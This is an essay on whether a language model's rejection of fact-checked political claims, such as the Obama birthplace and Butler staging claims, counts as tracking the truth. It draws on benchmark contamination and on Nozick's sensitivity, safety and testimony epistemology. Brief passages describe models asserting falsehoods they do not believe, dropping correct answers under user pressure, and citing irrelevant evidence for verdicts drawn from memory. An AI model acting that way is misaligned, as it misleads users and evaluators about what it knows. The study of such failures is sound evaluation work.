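# Whether a language model's deference to memorized fact-checks counts as tracking the truth

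## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. People now routinely ask them whether political claims are true. Professional fact-checkers have already answered many of those questions in online articles, so a model that correctly rejects a false claim may be repeating a rebuttal from its training text. One can see the model as a student who saw the answer key, or as no different from a voter who knows the claim is false because a newspaper reported it.

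Consider three false claims.

- The *birthplace claim*, popular on the American right: Barack Obama's birthplace is Kenya.
- The *staging claim*, popular on the American left: Donald Trump's campaign staged the shooting at his rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024.
- The *poverty claim*, popular with nobody: in 2020 more Americans lived below the official poverty line than lived in Texas and Florida combined.

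Fact-checkers have repeatedly rebutted the birthplace claim since 2008. Hawaii holds the birth record, and two Honolulu newspapers printed notices of the birth in August 1961. Fact-checkers also rebutted the staging claim within days of the shooting, in which the gunman killed one spectator and badly wounded two more. The poverty claim was invented for illustration, so no fact-checker has addressed it, but anyone can refute it from public figures. The official poverty rate for 2020 was 11.4 per cent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure in one of its test items. In a population of about 331 million, that rate amounts to just under 38 million people, while Texas and Florida together had nearly 51 million.

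Suppose a model firmly rejects the birthplace and staging claims every time, but calls the poverty claim plausible in one conversation and doubtful in the next. What does its success on the two famous claims show?

### What a fact-check contains and how a model comes by it

A fact-check is a published article in which a professional organisation examines a public claim and gives a verdict on it. The usual example in this research is PolitiFact, an American site that has rated politicians' statements since 2007. *That is a Known Lie* (2020), a paper about matching new claims to old fact-checks, describes a PolitiFact fact-check as a truth value plus an article that gives the background and explains the rating, and notes that other sites work similarly. PolitiFact's scale has six steps, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", for false statements that are also ridiculous.

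The evidence takes up most of the article. According to *Our on-the-record sourcing*, a statement of PolitiFact's methods on the site of the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL, the reporter contacts whoever made the claim, reads what other fact-checkers have found, searches databases, consults experts and publishes a list of sources. Finally, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor, who takes it to two other editors. The same rules put the burden of proof on the speaker, so a rating is partly a judgment on whether the speaker could back the statement up.

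Published fact-checks are easy to collect. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gathered 25,224 claims with their verdicts by crawling PolitiFact's public archive, and a company assembling training text can do the same. For ten years fact-checkers have also attached a tag called ClaimReview to their articles. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes how the tag lets search engines, apps and social media platforms find fact-checks and show them elsewhere. The fields that Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)* requires include a short summary of the claim, preferably under 75 characters, and the rating. Neither field contains the evidence, so a crawler collects only a claim and a verdict from any site that displays just those two fields.

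A model's training text can include this material only if it was published by a certain date, called the model's *training cutoff*. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) lists an October 2023 cutoff for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024. That model could have absorbed fifteen years of writing about the birthplace claim but nothing about Butler. Whether a claim counts as heavily fact-checked therefore depends on the model as well as the claim.

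Training adjusts the model's internal numbers rather than storing the articles themselves. The model predicts each next word in a passage, and the training procedure then changes the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. One pass over one article has only a small effect. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviews experiments in which word-for-word recall required repeated exposure to the same text, and concludes that presence in the training data does not guarantee memorization. The birthplace claim has had that repetition, but an obscure rating of a state senator's remark about sewage bonds probably has not.

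DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to place PolitiFact claims on the six-step scale. Working from memory, without web search, the models matched the published verdict only about 20 to 42 per cent of the time, even though every verdict was on the open web. Yet *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right on more than 90 per cent of "Pants on Fire" claims when only the broad category counted. Those two models are old, and newer ones may well recall more. Still, a model that is poor at exact ratings but excellent at spotting the worst falsehoods has evidently retained something coarser than a copy of PolitiFact's archive.

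### Verdict, evidence or habit

That something could take three forms. A model may have a *retained verdict*, meaning that it links the sentence about Kenya with "false" but has little other information about the claim. It may have *retained evidence*, such as the Hawaiian record and the newspaper notices, from which it could work out the verdict again. Or it may have only a *habit of rejection*, a tendency to answer "false" to any claim that sounds like a conspiracy theory.

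The habit would improve a model's accuracy, though it may look like the least likely of the three. In the sample that DeVerna and colleagues used, about 60 per cent of the claims were rated "Mostly False" or worse, because fact-checkers seek out statements that look doubtful. A claim's wording also helps predict its rating. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on the words of claims alone, without evidence or background knowledge. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, it chose the right label 55 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for random guessing. Part of that gain comes from learning which label is most common. But on macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, the classifier still scored 37, against 23 for guessing. If a classifier can learn that much from word counts,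 a language model can too.

There is some direct evidence of rejection without knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked models loaded questions about German parties, such as whether voters had found out that a party favoured a policy it actually opposed. They also asked about each position directly, six times, to test what the models knew. On the far-right AfD, GPT-4o tended to reject the false premise even when it had answered only two or three of the six direct questions correctly, which is what guessing would produce. The researchers call this "a general effect rather than a knowledge-dependent one". However, this finding concerns only one party and one model. Across all the parties, GPT-4o went along with the false premise slightly more often (41 per cent) than it rejected it (38 per cent).

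Models also don't reject everything conspiratorial. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) tested them on general survey statements and found moderate agreement that nothing happens by coincidence and that the truth is kept from the public, but no such agreement with beliefs about UFOs. If there is a habit, it is probably tied much more to particular people, parties and topics than to the conspiratorial style in general.

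All three forms produce the same correct answers on the birthplace and staging claims, and the poverty claim does not distinguish them either. A model with any of the three might waver on the poverty claim, because there is no verdict on it to recall, evidence about Hawaii does not bear on it, and it does not sound like a conspiracy theory. The wavering would show only that a model can get the famous claims right without being able to combine public statistics.

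Other questions do separate them. Only a model that has retained evidence, not just a verdict, has a basis for answering whether Honolulu newspapers announced Obama's birth in 1961. A model relying on habit alone would deny that American government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study the disease, although they did so at Tuskegee.

The difference matters because a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons can abandon it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models abandon the scientific consensus when a user voices doubt. They generally held firm, but some did so only by accident, and their firmness did not carry over to other subjects or later turns of the conversation. Their behaviour in the original test did not distinguish them from the other models that held firm.

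### Accuracy, honesty and truth-tracking

"The model got it right" can mean several things. *Accuracy* is agreement between what the model believes and the facts. *Honesty* is agreement between what it asserts and what it believes. Whether a program believes anything in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a stand-in: the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. A belief is *truth-tracking* if it would have been different had the facts been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known exact form.

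A model can be accurate but dishonest, for example if it always gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu when asked neutrally, but writes that he comes from Kenya when asked to write a leaflet for a campaign that wants that story. It can also be honest but inaccurate, if it has the population figures wrong, consistently accepts the poverty claim, and tells the user that it accepts it.

A model can fail to track the truth even when its belief is correct and it reports that belief faithfully. For example, a model might reject the claim that the campaign staged the shooting only because it rejects every story about a staged shooting. It would have given the same answer if the campaign had staged the shooting and investigators had proved it. An evaluation that scores answers against a key will not detect this failure, because the model's answer is correct in the actual world.

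### Confound or knowledge

A *confound* is a factor that affects a test score but isn't what the test aims to measure. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model is equally strict with falsehoods from both parties by giving it a hundred false claims popular on the right and a hundred popular on the left. If fact-checkers have written ten times as much about one set, the model may do better on that set for that reason alone. The gap would look like political bias but would come from a difference in *coverage*, meaning how often fact-checkers and others had rebutted each claim in text available at training time.

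Those who regard memorized fact-checks as a confound can add that a test score should help predict how a model will handle users' claims, including ones nobody has checked yet. Success on the birthplace claim is weak evidence of that. Testers already worry about *contamination*, the presence in training data of test items, their answers or the evidence for them. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contamination can inflate results. Tests built from fact-check archives are an extreme case, because the archive supplies the answers and is also likely to be in the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that copying across repositories and forums makes even newly released test material hard to keep out of later models' training data.

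A model can also answer from memory when a test is meant to measure its use of evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim with a set of sentences, asked for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on the supplied evidence should have switched to "not enough information". Many kept their verdict, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence instead. Some of the remaining sentences may also have supported the claim, so some unchanged verdicts may not have come from memory. But first-round accuracy could not have shown whether a model relied on the evidence or on memory.

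The evidence on claims from after a model's training cutoff is mixed. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on claims from before 2024 to 49 per cent on claims from after its cutoff. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model's accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Neither result isolates the effect of memory. A new claim can concern an old event, which may explain part of the rise, and some new claims can be judged by common sense. The two tests also used different claims, and claims vary a good deal in difficulty.

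The opposing position starts from how people know political facts. Almost nobody who knows where Obama was born has inspected the Hawaiian record. They learned it from people who had checked or who relied on others who had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* notes that we get a great many of our beliefs this way. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer also needs reasons to trust the speaker or whether the speaker's actual reliability is enough, but few conclude that people know only what they have verified themselves. A fact-check is also better than most hearsay. If the Hawaiian record had not existed, reporters looking for it would have had a good chance of finding that out, and a model trained on their articles would have learned something different. On this view, a test should not exclude the birthplace claim just because the model has read about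 it.

The position has a further point in its favour, which is harder to answer. A model without search can learn about politics only through text, and even the correct reply to the poverty claim depends on remembered census figures. If an evaluator excluded every question that a model answers from memory, no political questions would be left. The objection therefore has to be to a particular kind of memory, and its defenders need to say which kind and why.

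To decide between the two positions, an evaluator needs to know whether the model would have given a different verdict if careful checkers had found different facts, and whether a careless source would have influenced it less. The evaluator also has to say what the score is for, because an answer can be knowledge and still be a poor guide to how the model will handle a claim that nobody has checked.

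## Choosing a standard for tracking the truth

One question is whether a model would have answered differently if careful checkers had found different facts. Philosophers have studied counterfactual questions like this for decades, because the answers seem to separate knowledge from luck. A lucky guesser is right, but would have made the same guess even if the answer had been different. The main standards are Robert Nozick's tracking conditions, safety and process reliabilism. They agree about most everyday beliefs but disagree about a model that rejects the birthplace claim out of habit.

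### Nozick's tracking conditions

Nozick published his account in *Philosophical Explanations* in 1981. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, gives four conditions. A person knows a proposition *p* when:

1. *p* is true;
2. the person believes *p*;
3. if *p* were false, the person would not believe it;
4. if *p* were true, the person would believe it.

Condition 3 is called *sensitivity* and condition 4 *adherence*. A belief that meets both tracks the truth. Nozick called condition 3 "variation" and used "sensitivity" for the pair, as Becker and Black note in *The resilience of sensitivity*, but most later writers use "sensitivity" only for condition 3.

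Sensitivity requires a person to avoid error only in the situation that would have come about if *p* had been false, with as little else changed as possible. Philosophers call this the closest possible world in which *p* is false. Suppose you have excellent evidence that a colleague owns a Ford, and you conclude that somebody in your office owns one. The colleague no longer does, but a stranger visiting the office does. Your belief is well supported, but it is true by luck. If nobody in the office had owned a Ford, you would still have believed that somebody did, because of your evidence about the colleague.

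Adherence requires more than that *p* is true and the person believes it, because it also covers nearby situations in which *p* stays true and something else changes. Nozick illustrates this with an example borrowed from Gilbert Harman. Assassins kill a dictator, and the first newspaper editions report it. Then every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies the story, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick is reluctant to call this knowledge, because that person would have given up the belief if they had heard the denials. A model could be in the same position if its training text happened to include the first reports but not the denials.

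The four conditions still give the wrong result in a simple case, which Zhao (2025) discusses in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. She therefore fails condition 3, although she plainly knows that he is well. Nozick solved this by holding the method fixed. The grandmother formed her belief by looking at her grandson, and if he were ill, looking at him would not lead her to believe he was well. Sensitivity now means that if *p* were false, the person would not believe it *by the same method*, and adherence gets the same clause.

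When a model rejects a claim, the belief *p* is that the claim is false, so it is easy to apply these conditions backwards. The belief is sensitive if the model, using the same method, would not have rejected the claim had it been true. It is adherent if the model would still reject the false claim after a small change, such as a different wording of the question or a different sample of training text. A model that gives inconsistent answers about the poverty claim has an adherence problem even in the conversations where it answers correctly.

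### Objections to sensitivity, and two rivals

Ernest Sosa's rubbish chute is the best-known case against sensitivity. Ernie drops a bag down the rubbish chute in his apartment block. He knows that the chute is regularly maintained and has never failed, and a few moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement. Surely he knows that it is. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still have believed that it was in the basement.

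One reply is that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very likely* in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, because people ordinarily think they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. A better reply is that the chute is so reliable that a snag is a remote possibility. If the bag were not in the basement, the more likely reason would be that Ernie had been busy and never dropped it, or that the chute was shut for repairs. In either case, he would not believe that the bag was there.

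Whether that reply works depends on where the method clause goes, and Zhao distinguishes two readings. On what we can call the *strict reading*, we look for the closest world in which *p* is false *and the person still uses the method*. Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down, so *p* can be false only if the bag snags, and his belief is insensitive. On the *loose reading*, we look for the closest world in which *p* is false, whatever method the person uses there, and ask whether the person believes *p* by the original method. Ernie never dropped the bag in that world, so he doesn't believe *p* by that method, and his belief is sensitive.

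However, the loose reading counts some beliefs as sensitive when it shouldn't. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so poor that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, the family would keep him away and reassure her, so she would not form a false belief *by looking*. Her belief is therefore sensitive on the loose reading, even though she can learn almost nothing about his health by looking. Zhao concludes that neither reading handles every case, because the strict one rules out too much knowledge from past experience and the loose one counts some lucky beliefs as knowledge. The choice between them decides the birthplace case.

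Another objection came from a case that Nozick counted as a success. Henry drives through countryside full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. If it hadn't been a barn, it might well have been a façade, and he would have believed the same thing. His belief is therefore insensitive, which gives the intuitive result that he doesn't know. Saul Kripke changed the case so that the real barn is red and nobody can build a red façade. Henry's belief that he sees a *red barn* is now sensitive, since no façade would have produced it, but his belief that he sees a *barn* is still insensitive. So he seems to know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn. Smith (2016), in *Challenges and Suggestions for a Social Account of Testimonial Sensitivity*, mentions that one could reply to cases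 like this by adding further conditions for knowledge or by describing the method more finely.

Kripke's case reflects a general feature of Nozick's account, which denies *closure*. Most philosophers accept this principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* states roughly as follows: if you know *p*, and believe *q* because you know that *p* entails *q*, then you know *q*. Writing in Jerusalem, Nozick held that he knew both that he was sitting on a chair there and that this entailed he was not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain to make him believe he was in Jerusalem. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he wasn't, so by his account he didn't know that he wasn't. He thought this was a virtue of the account because it explains why the sceptic's argument is so unsettling and why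 ordinary knowledge survives it.

Many readers found this consequence unacceptable, and some defenders of tracking have tried to avoid it. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, drops the requirement that every known belief must track the truth. A person can know something either by tracking it or by inferring it from things that the person tracks. However, sensitivity gradually declines with each inference. If sensitivity to the premise is at least 0.95, and the conclusion depends on the premise to the same degree, sensitivity to the conclusion may fall to about 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two and 0.81 after three. Roush therefore limits the number of steps. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* instead requires that the person's *reasons*, rather than the belief, would not exist if the belief were false.

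A belief is *safe* if, formed the way it was, it could not easily have been false. To test for safety, we look at nearby situations in which the person believes *p* and ask whether *p* is true in them, rather than supposing that *p* is false and asking what the person would believe. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Ernie's is safe if snags are rare enough, and so is Nozick's belief that he is not in a tank. Becker and Black report John Greco's argument that safety suits the purpose of the concept of knowledge, which is to pick out good informants. Someone who asks for directions doesn't care what the informant would believe under the influence of an evil demon. People who ask a chatbot about politics are also looking for a good informant, so Greco's argument has some force here.

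But safety has a weakness that matters a great deal for fact-checks. Roush notes that any belief in a logical truth is automatically safe, because it could not have been false, even if the person doesn't really understand why it is true. Similarly, if a claim could not *easily* have been true, a person could reject it for a silly reason and the rejection would still be safe.

*Process reliabilism* focuses on the process that produces a belief rather than on the single belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, its simplest form counts a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. Ernie does well on this standard. Henry does too, at least at first, because eyesight is generally reliable. Alvin Goldman, the theory's most influential advocate, accordingly distinguished a process's reliability across all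 its uses (global reliability) from its reliability in situations like the one at hand (local reliability).

The familiar problem is deciding which process to assess, which Conee and Feldman call the generality problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. When a model rejects the birthplace claim, it is at once answering a political question from memory, repeating a professional fact-checker's verdict, and rejecting a rumour about a president. These processes probably have different success rates.

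### When the method is believing what someone says

Nozick's method clause works well enough for his example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. It is much harder to apply to testimony, and a model that has read fact-checks relies almost entirely on testimony.

If the method is defined as "believing what someone tells you", there is no stable answer to whether a belief tracks the truth. Sanford Goldberg's ROOM case, which Smith retells, shows why. A woman walks into a room where everyone is an expert liar except one honest and competent man. By chance she meets the honest man, who tells her something true, and she believes him. Most people feel that she doesn't know it. But whether her belief tracks the truth depends on what we imagine changing. If the fact stays the same and she meets a liar instead, she believes a falsehood, so she fails adherence. If the fact changes and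 she still meets the honest man, he tells her so, and she passes. Both scenarios fit the definition of the method.

*Transferring Knowledge* (Graham 2000) gives a version closer to web text. Plotters pay or threaten every newspaper reporter in a small country to report that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. Only Andy refuses. The assassination takes place, Andy sees it and reports it, and Jenny reads his column. She would have believed another paper if it had been closer to hand. Graham holds that Andy knows the president was assassinated but denies that Jenny does. Reading an honest source is not enough for knowledge if the reader would have believed the dishonest ones just as readily.

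Graham then gives two versions of the story of the boy who cried wolf. In the first, the boy has lied many times, but the fright of seeing a real wolf immediately cures him, and he now cries "wolf" only because there is one. Graham thinks a passing stranger can learn from him, just as one can learn from a thermometer that used to be broken and now works. In the second, the boy also sees a wolf, but he enjoys making random announcements and flips a coin to decide what to report. It lands heads, so he cries "wolf". The stranger's belief is true but isn't knowledge. Both boys say the same thing in the same situation, so the difference must lie in how each came to say it.

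Goldberg concluded that the method should include the speaker. The stranger's method is then "believing this boy, whose report came about in this way". For the birthplace claim, the model's method becomes something like "learning from reporters who looked for the Hawaiian record and found it", rather than "learning from web text". Learning from a fact-check that a reporter made up would be a different method, even if the verdict were the same.

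In *Relying on Others*, Goldberg extended the idea to process reliabilism, arguing that the speaker's thinking is part of the process that produces the hearer's belief. Critics accept that a careless speaker can deprive the hearer of knowledge but doubt that this makes the hearer's belief unjustified. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, discusses a patient whose doctor either tests for a throat infection or only pretends to and guesses. The patient trusts the doctor in the same way in both cases and seems equally justified. Malmgren, reviewing the book, adds that the idea applies too broadly. If I see someone sprinting away from the beach and conclude that a tsunami is coming, my reliability depends on the runner's thinking, even though the runner hasn't told me anything.

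This dispute matters to evaluators because a model might absorb a careful fact-check and a sloppy one in the same way. If Goldberg is right, the two resulting beliefs differ in justification as well as in whether they are knowledge. If the critics are right, the model has done equally well both times and only its luck with sources differs. Either way, examining the model alone won't reveal the difference, so an evaluator also needs information about the fact-checkers.

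Smith thinks Goldberg's proposal is still incomplete. If there had been no wolf, nothing would have frightened the boy into honesty, so he would have gone on lying and cried "wolf" anyway, and the stranger would have believed him. So the stranger doesn't know there is a wolf after all. Smith contrasts him with a boy who reforms *before* seeing any wolf, after hearing how villagers in a neighbouring village ignored a girl who had lied before, and died for it. That boy would have stayed silent if there had been no wolf.

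The larger complaint is that Goldberg's proposal leaves out the hearer, who has to judge whom to believe. Smith argues that the method should include the hearer's sensitivity to the speaker's credibility. For a model, a good source is therefore not enough. If the model would have absorbed a clickbait site's verdict just as readily had it appeared often enough, the model resembles Jenny at the newsstand. Experiments would have to determine whether models do weigh the credibility of sources.

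Smith also finds a problem with this answer. Suppose Judy, a reliable friend of the host, is giving people directions to a party. She tells you the truth, but if you had come dressed as a traffic warden, the costume she plans to wear herself, she would have sent you the wrong way out of annoyance. You nearly did wear that costume. The better you are at identifying reliable people, the less you question what they say, and so the more likely you are to believe them on the rare occasion when they mislead you. Smith sees no way to repair the sensitivity conditions from within, and thinks their defenders have to show that such occasions don't matter or hardly ever arise. Fact-checkers may be in a better position than Judy, because an error caused by one person's mood is unlikely to get past three editors and a rival outlet working on the same claim. But a mistake they all share could go uncorrected,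 and a model that had learned to trust fact-checkers would repeat it.

### Had the claim been true

The test for a model that rejects a fact-checked claim has two parts, one for the speaker and one for the hearer. The first is whether the fact-checkers would have said the claim was true if it had been. The second is whether the model would then have followed them.

The word "then" matters because the second question is about what the model would do if the claim were true and the checkers, along with everybody else who wrote about it, had reported this. Asking whether the model would have accepted the claim if the checkers had rated it true is a different question. The closest world in which PolitiFact rates the birthplace claim "True" is probably one in which PolitiFact has made a mistake and Obama was still born in Honolulu. In that world, a sensible model would reject PolitiFact's rating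 and agree with the newspapers and the Hawaiian record.

**Facts about the past.** Suppose Obama's mother had given birth in Kenya. Reporters looking for the Hawaiian record would probably have found nothing, and the model would have trained on different fact-checks, biographies, court filings and encyclopedia entries. Whether it retained a verdict or the evidence, it would probably have learned something else, so its rejection of the claim that Obama was born in Kenya looks sensitive.

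However, if Obama had been born in Kenya, he might never have run for president, and then nobody would have checked his birthplace. On the loose reading of the method clause, this makes the model's belief trivially sensitive, because without a fact-check the model could not have learned a false belief from one. Worse, a model that only has the habit of rejecting claims that sound like conspiracy theories also passes on the loose reading. If every biography of Obama gave Kenya as his birthplace, the claim would not sound like a conspiracy theory, and the model would not use the habit.

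The strict reading avoids both results. Under this reading, we hold fixed that checkers investigated and the model learned from them, and ask whether this would have led the model to the truth. For the habit, we hold fixed that the claim sounds like a conspiracy theory, and the model rejects the claim whether or not it is true. This is a good reason to use the strict reading in evaluations, even though Ernie fails it.

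Some fact-checks resemble Ernie's belief. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a claim can get a bad rating because nobody could support it. Such a claim would have received the same rating if it had been true but the evidence had stayed hidden. A rating based on finding the birth record tracks the truth much better than one based on finding no evidence, and an evaluator can usually tell from the article which basis the checkers had.

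Safety and process reliabilism are less useful for detecting the habit of rejecting claims that sound like conspiracy theories. The birthplace claim could not easily have been true, because that would have required a different journey in 1961. The model is therefore right in every nearby situation where it rejects the claim, so even a rejection out of pure habit counts as safe. A defender of safety can reply that we should also look at other beliefs the model could easily have formed in the same way, such as a denial of the Tuskegee study. That seems right, but it brings back the generality problem, because someone has to decide which beliefs count as formed in the same way. Process reliabilism has the further difficulty that if most claims that sound like conspiracy theories are false, rejecting all of them is a fairly reliable process.

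**Facts that change after the training cutoff.** Suppose that in 2023 a governor says the state's unemployment rate is below the national rate. Fact-checkers show that it is above, and a model learns this. In 2025 the state's rate drops below the national one. A user who asks the model in 2026 whether the state's rate is below the national one gets the old verdict. The fact-checkers may well have updated their article, but the model's training data would not include the update.

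The belief fails all three standards. It is insensitive because the change came too late to affect the model. It would have been unsafe even in a year when the old verdict happened to be right, because unemployment rates change easily. And remembering old economic figures is an unreliable way to learn current ones. Putting a date in the claim fixes the problem. The poverty claim is about 2020, so nothing that happens later can make it true, though statisticians could still revise the figures.

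Some claims, such as the staging claim, concern a fixed event about which the evidence keeps changing. If the campaign had staged the shooting, people might not have been able to prove it within days, when the first rebuttals came out. A model whose training text ended in July 2024 would have had only those early rebuttals, so its rejection of the claim would track the truth less well than that of a model trained on a year or more of investigation.

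Gerken describes Goldberg's idea that we sometimes reasonably disbelieve a claim because, if it were true, we would have heard about it by now. For a language model, this reasoning works only if someone was investigating the claim and had enough time to find and publish something before the training cutoff.

The staging claim can be extended to say that the campaign staged the shooting and that the fact-checkers know this and are covering it up. If the extended claim were true, the checkers would still call it false, because it says they are lying. A model that follows them would reject the claim whether or not it was true, so its rejection is insensitive. Making the model better at following reliable sources would not help.

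This has the same form as Nozick's tank case. Nozick held that a sceptical scenario threatens our knowledge of an ordinary fact only if it would, or might, have happened had the fact been otherwise. If Obama had been born in Kenya, the records would probably have been missing, rather than perfectly forged in Hawaii while every reporter who found out kept silent. So on Nozick's account, the model can know that the birthplace is Honolulu but can't know that there was no perfect forgery and universal silence, even though the first fact rules this out. Someone who accepts closure will find this absurd. Roush's account lets the model know that there was no cover-up by inferring it from the birthplace, but this makes the knowledge look rather easy to get. Roush says the same of her own earlier version, on which people could know that they are not brains in vats merely by tracking the fact that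 they have hands.

The model does better under the safety standard, because a cover-up on that scale is so remote a possibility that the model could not easily be wrong in denying it. Safety seems the right standard for a user who just wants to know whether to worry about the story. But the denial should not count as evidence that the model would have noticed a cover-up, which human readers of the same newspapers would also have missed.

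A claim is beyond the reach of sensitivity only when it accuses everyone from whom the model could have learned that it was true. "One website took money to rate this claim false" accuses only that website. Rival outlets, courts and disgruntled employees could still contradict the website, and a model could learn from them.

### From one claim to many

An evaluator can give a model many true claims and count how often it calls them false. This replaces the question of what would have happened if the birthplace in 1961 had been different, which nobody can test. The two questions about the checkers and the model then become two probabilities.

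Let *e* be the checkers' error rate on true claims, meaning how often they rate a true claim false. Let *u* be the chance that the model adopts the checkers' verdict. And let *b* be the model's own error rate on true claims when it doesn't adopt a verdict. The model can wrongly call a true claim false in two ways: it adopts a mistaken verdict, or it goes its own way and makes its own mistake. Adding them up gives

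P(model says "false", given that the claim is true) = *u* × *e* + (1 − *u*) × *b*.

With the invented values *e* = 0.05, *u* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, the first part is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, the second is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the total is 0.085. The model would wrongly reject 40 per cent of true claims without fact-checks, but rejects only 8.5 per cent with them. Nearly half of the remaining errors come from the one case in ten where it ignores the checkers. Deference helps whenever *e* is smaller than *b*, so the checkers only have to be better than the model is alone, though how good they are is an empirical question.

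The formula assumes that the model adopts "true" and "false" verdicts equally readily. This may be wrong, since fact-checkers publish many more negative verdicts than positive ones. Suppose the model adopts 95 per cent of "false" verdicts but only half of the "true" ones, with *e* and *b* as before. The error rate on true claims rises from 0.085 to about 0.24. An evaluator who measured *u* only on false claims would miss this increase.

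A model that rejects anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory has *u* = 0 and *b* = 1 for claims of that kind, so it calls every true one false. On an ordinary test, it may still outscore a model that follows the checkers. Suppose a test has a hundred claims that sound like conspiracy theories, of which 95 are false and 5 are true, and the model that follows the checkers has an error rate of 0.085 on false and true claims alike. That model gets between 91 and 92 right on average, while the habitual rejecter gets 95. The rejecter gets none of the five true claims right, where the other model usually gets four or five, but it more than makes up for this by getting about eight more of the false claims right. If the test contained only false claims, the rejecter would score 100%. A test of truth-tracking therefore needs a good number of true claims that *sound* false.

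The formula also applies to claims that accuse the checkers. If such a claim were true, the checkers would deny it, so *e* would be 1. With *u* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, the error rate would be 0.94, much worse than the model's 0.4 on its own. This is no reason for the model to stop deferring to fact-checkers, because such claims are hardly ever true. But an error rate averaged over these claims and the rest would not describe either group.

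Roush's version of sensitivity looks much like this formula. It replaces Nozick's "would not believe" with a high probability of not believing *p*, given that *p* is false. Here that probability is 1 − 0.085 = 0.915, which would meet a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.95. Roush lets whoever is judging set the threshold, according to how serious a mistake would be for them. But Roush's probability concerns a *single* proposition and covers all the ways it might have been false, weighted by their probability, whereas the evaluator's figure averages over *different* claims, all of them actually true.

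A low error rate across many claims doesn't show that a model meets Nozick's condition, which concerns one claim and the closest situation in which the facts about that claim are different. For this reason, Graham warns against thinking of reliability in "merely statistical" terms. His frightened boy has a terrible record, but what counts is whether he would have cried "wolf" on *this* occasion if there had been no wolf. Judy has a good record but would lie to anyone in the wrong costume. Similarly, a model could wrongly reject only 8.5 per cent of true claims and still be insensitive to the truth of a particular claim, perhaps because all the checkers relied on the same bad document.

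So the frequency is evidence about the single claim only to the extent that the test claims resemble it in the ways that affect *e*, *u* and *b*. For the birthplace claim, suitable test claims are true claims about the past that sound like conspiracy theories, that checkers could settle from records, and that got plenty of attention before the training cutoff. The Tuskegee study fits fairly well. A model's mistakes on true but obscure claims about last month's unemployment figures are very weak evidence about whether it would have detected a birth in Kenya.

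## Deciding whether a model learns from fact-checks as people learn from experts

Most people would say that a newspaper reader who believes the reports about Obama's Hawaiian birth record has learned where he was born. Whether a model trained on the same reports has also learned this depends on whether learning requires something that the reader does and the model might not. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a hearer has to do to learn from testimony.

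### What a hearer has to contribute

David Hume thought that we believe reports because we have seen for ourselves that they usually match the facts. His modern followers are *reductionists*, who hold that learning from other people comes down to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require a hearer to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. They also require that the hearer have no undefeated *defeater*, meaning an unanswered reason to doubt the source or what it says.

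Some reductionists look for reasons to trust testimony in general, but these are hard to find. If you check Alice's story with Bill and Bill's with Carly, you either come back to Alice or never stop. Testimony also varies in reliability by subject. Your friends are probably excellent sources on their own taste in music but worse ones on politics. Elizabeth Fricker, who raised this last objection, defends a local version of reductionism, on which hearers need reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion and should watch for signs of untrustworthiness. A common counterexample is a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions to the hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger, yet seems justified in believing the directions.

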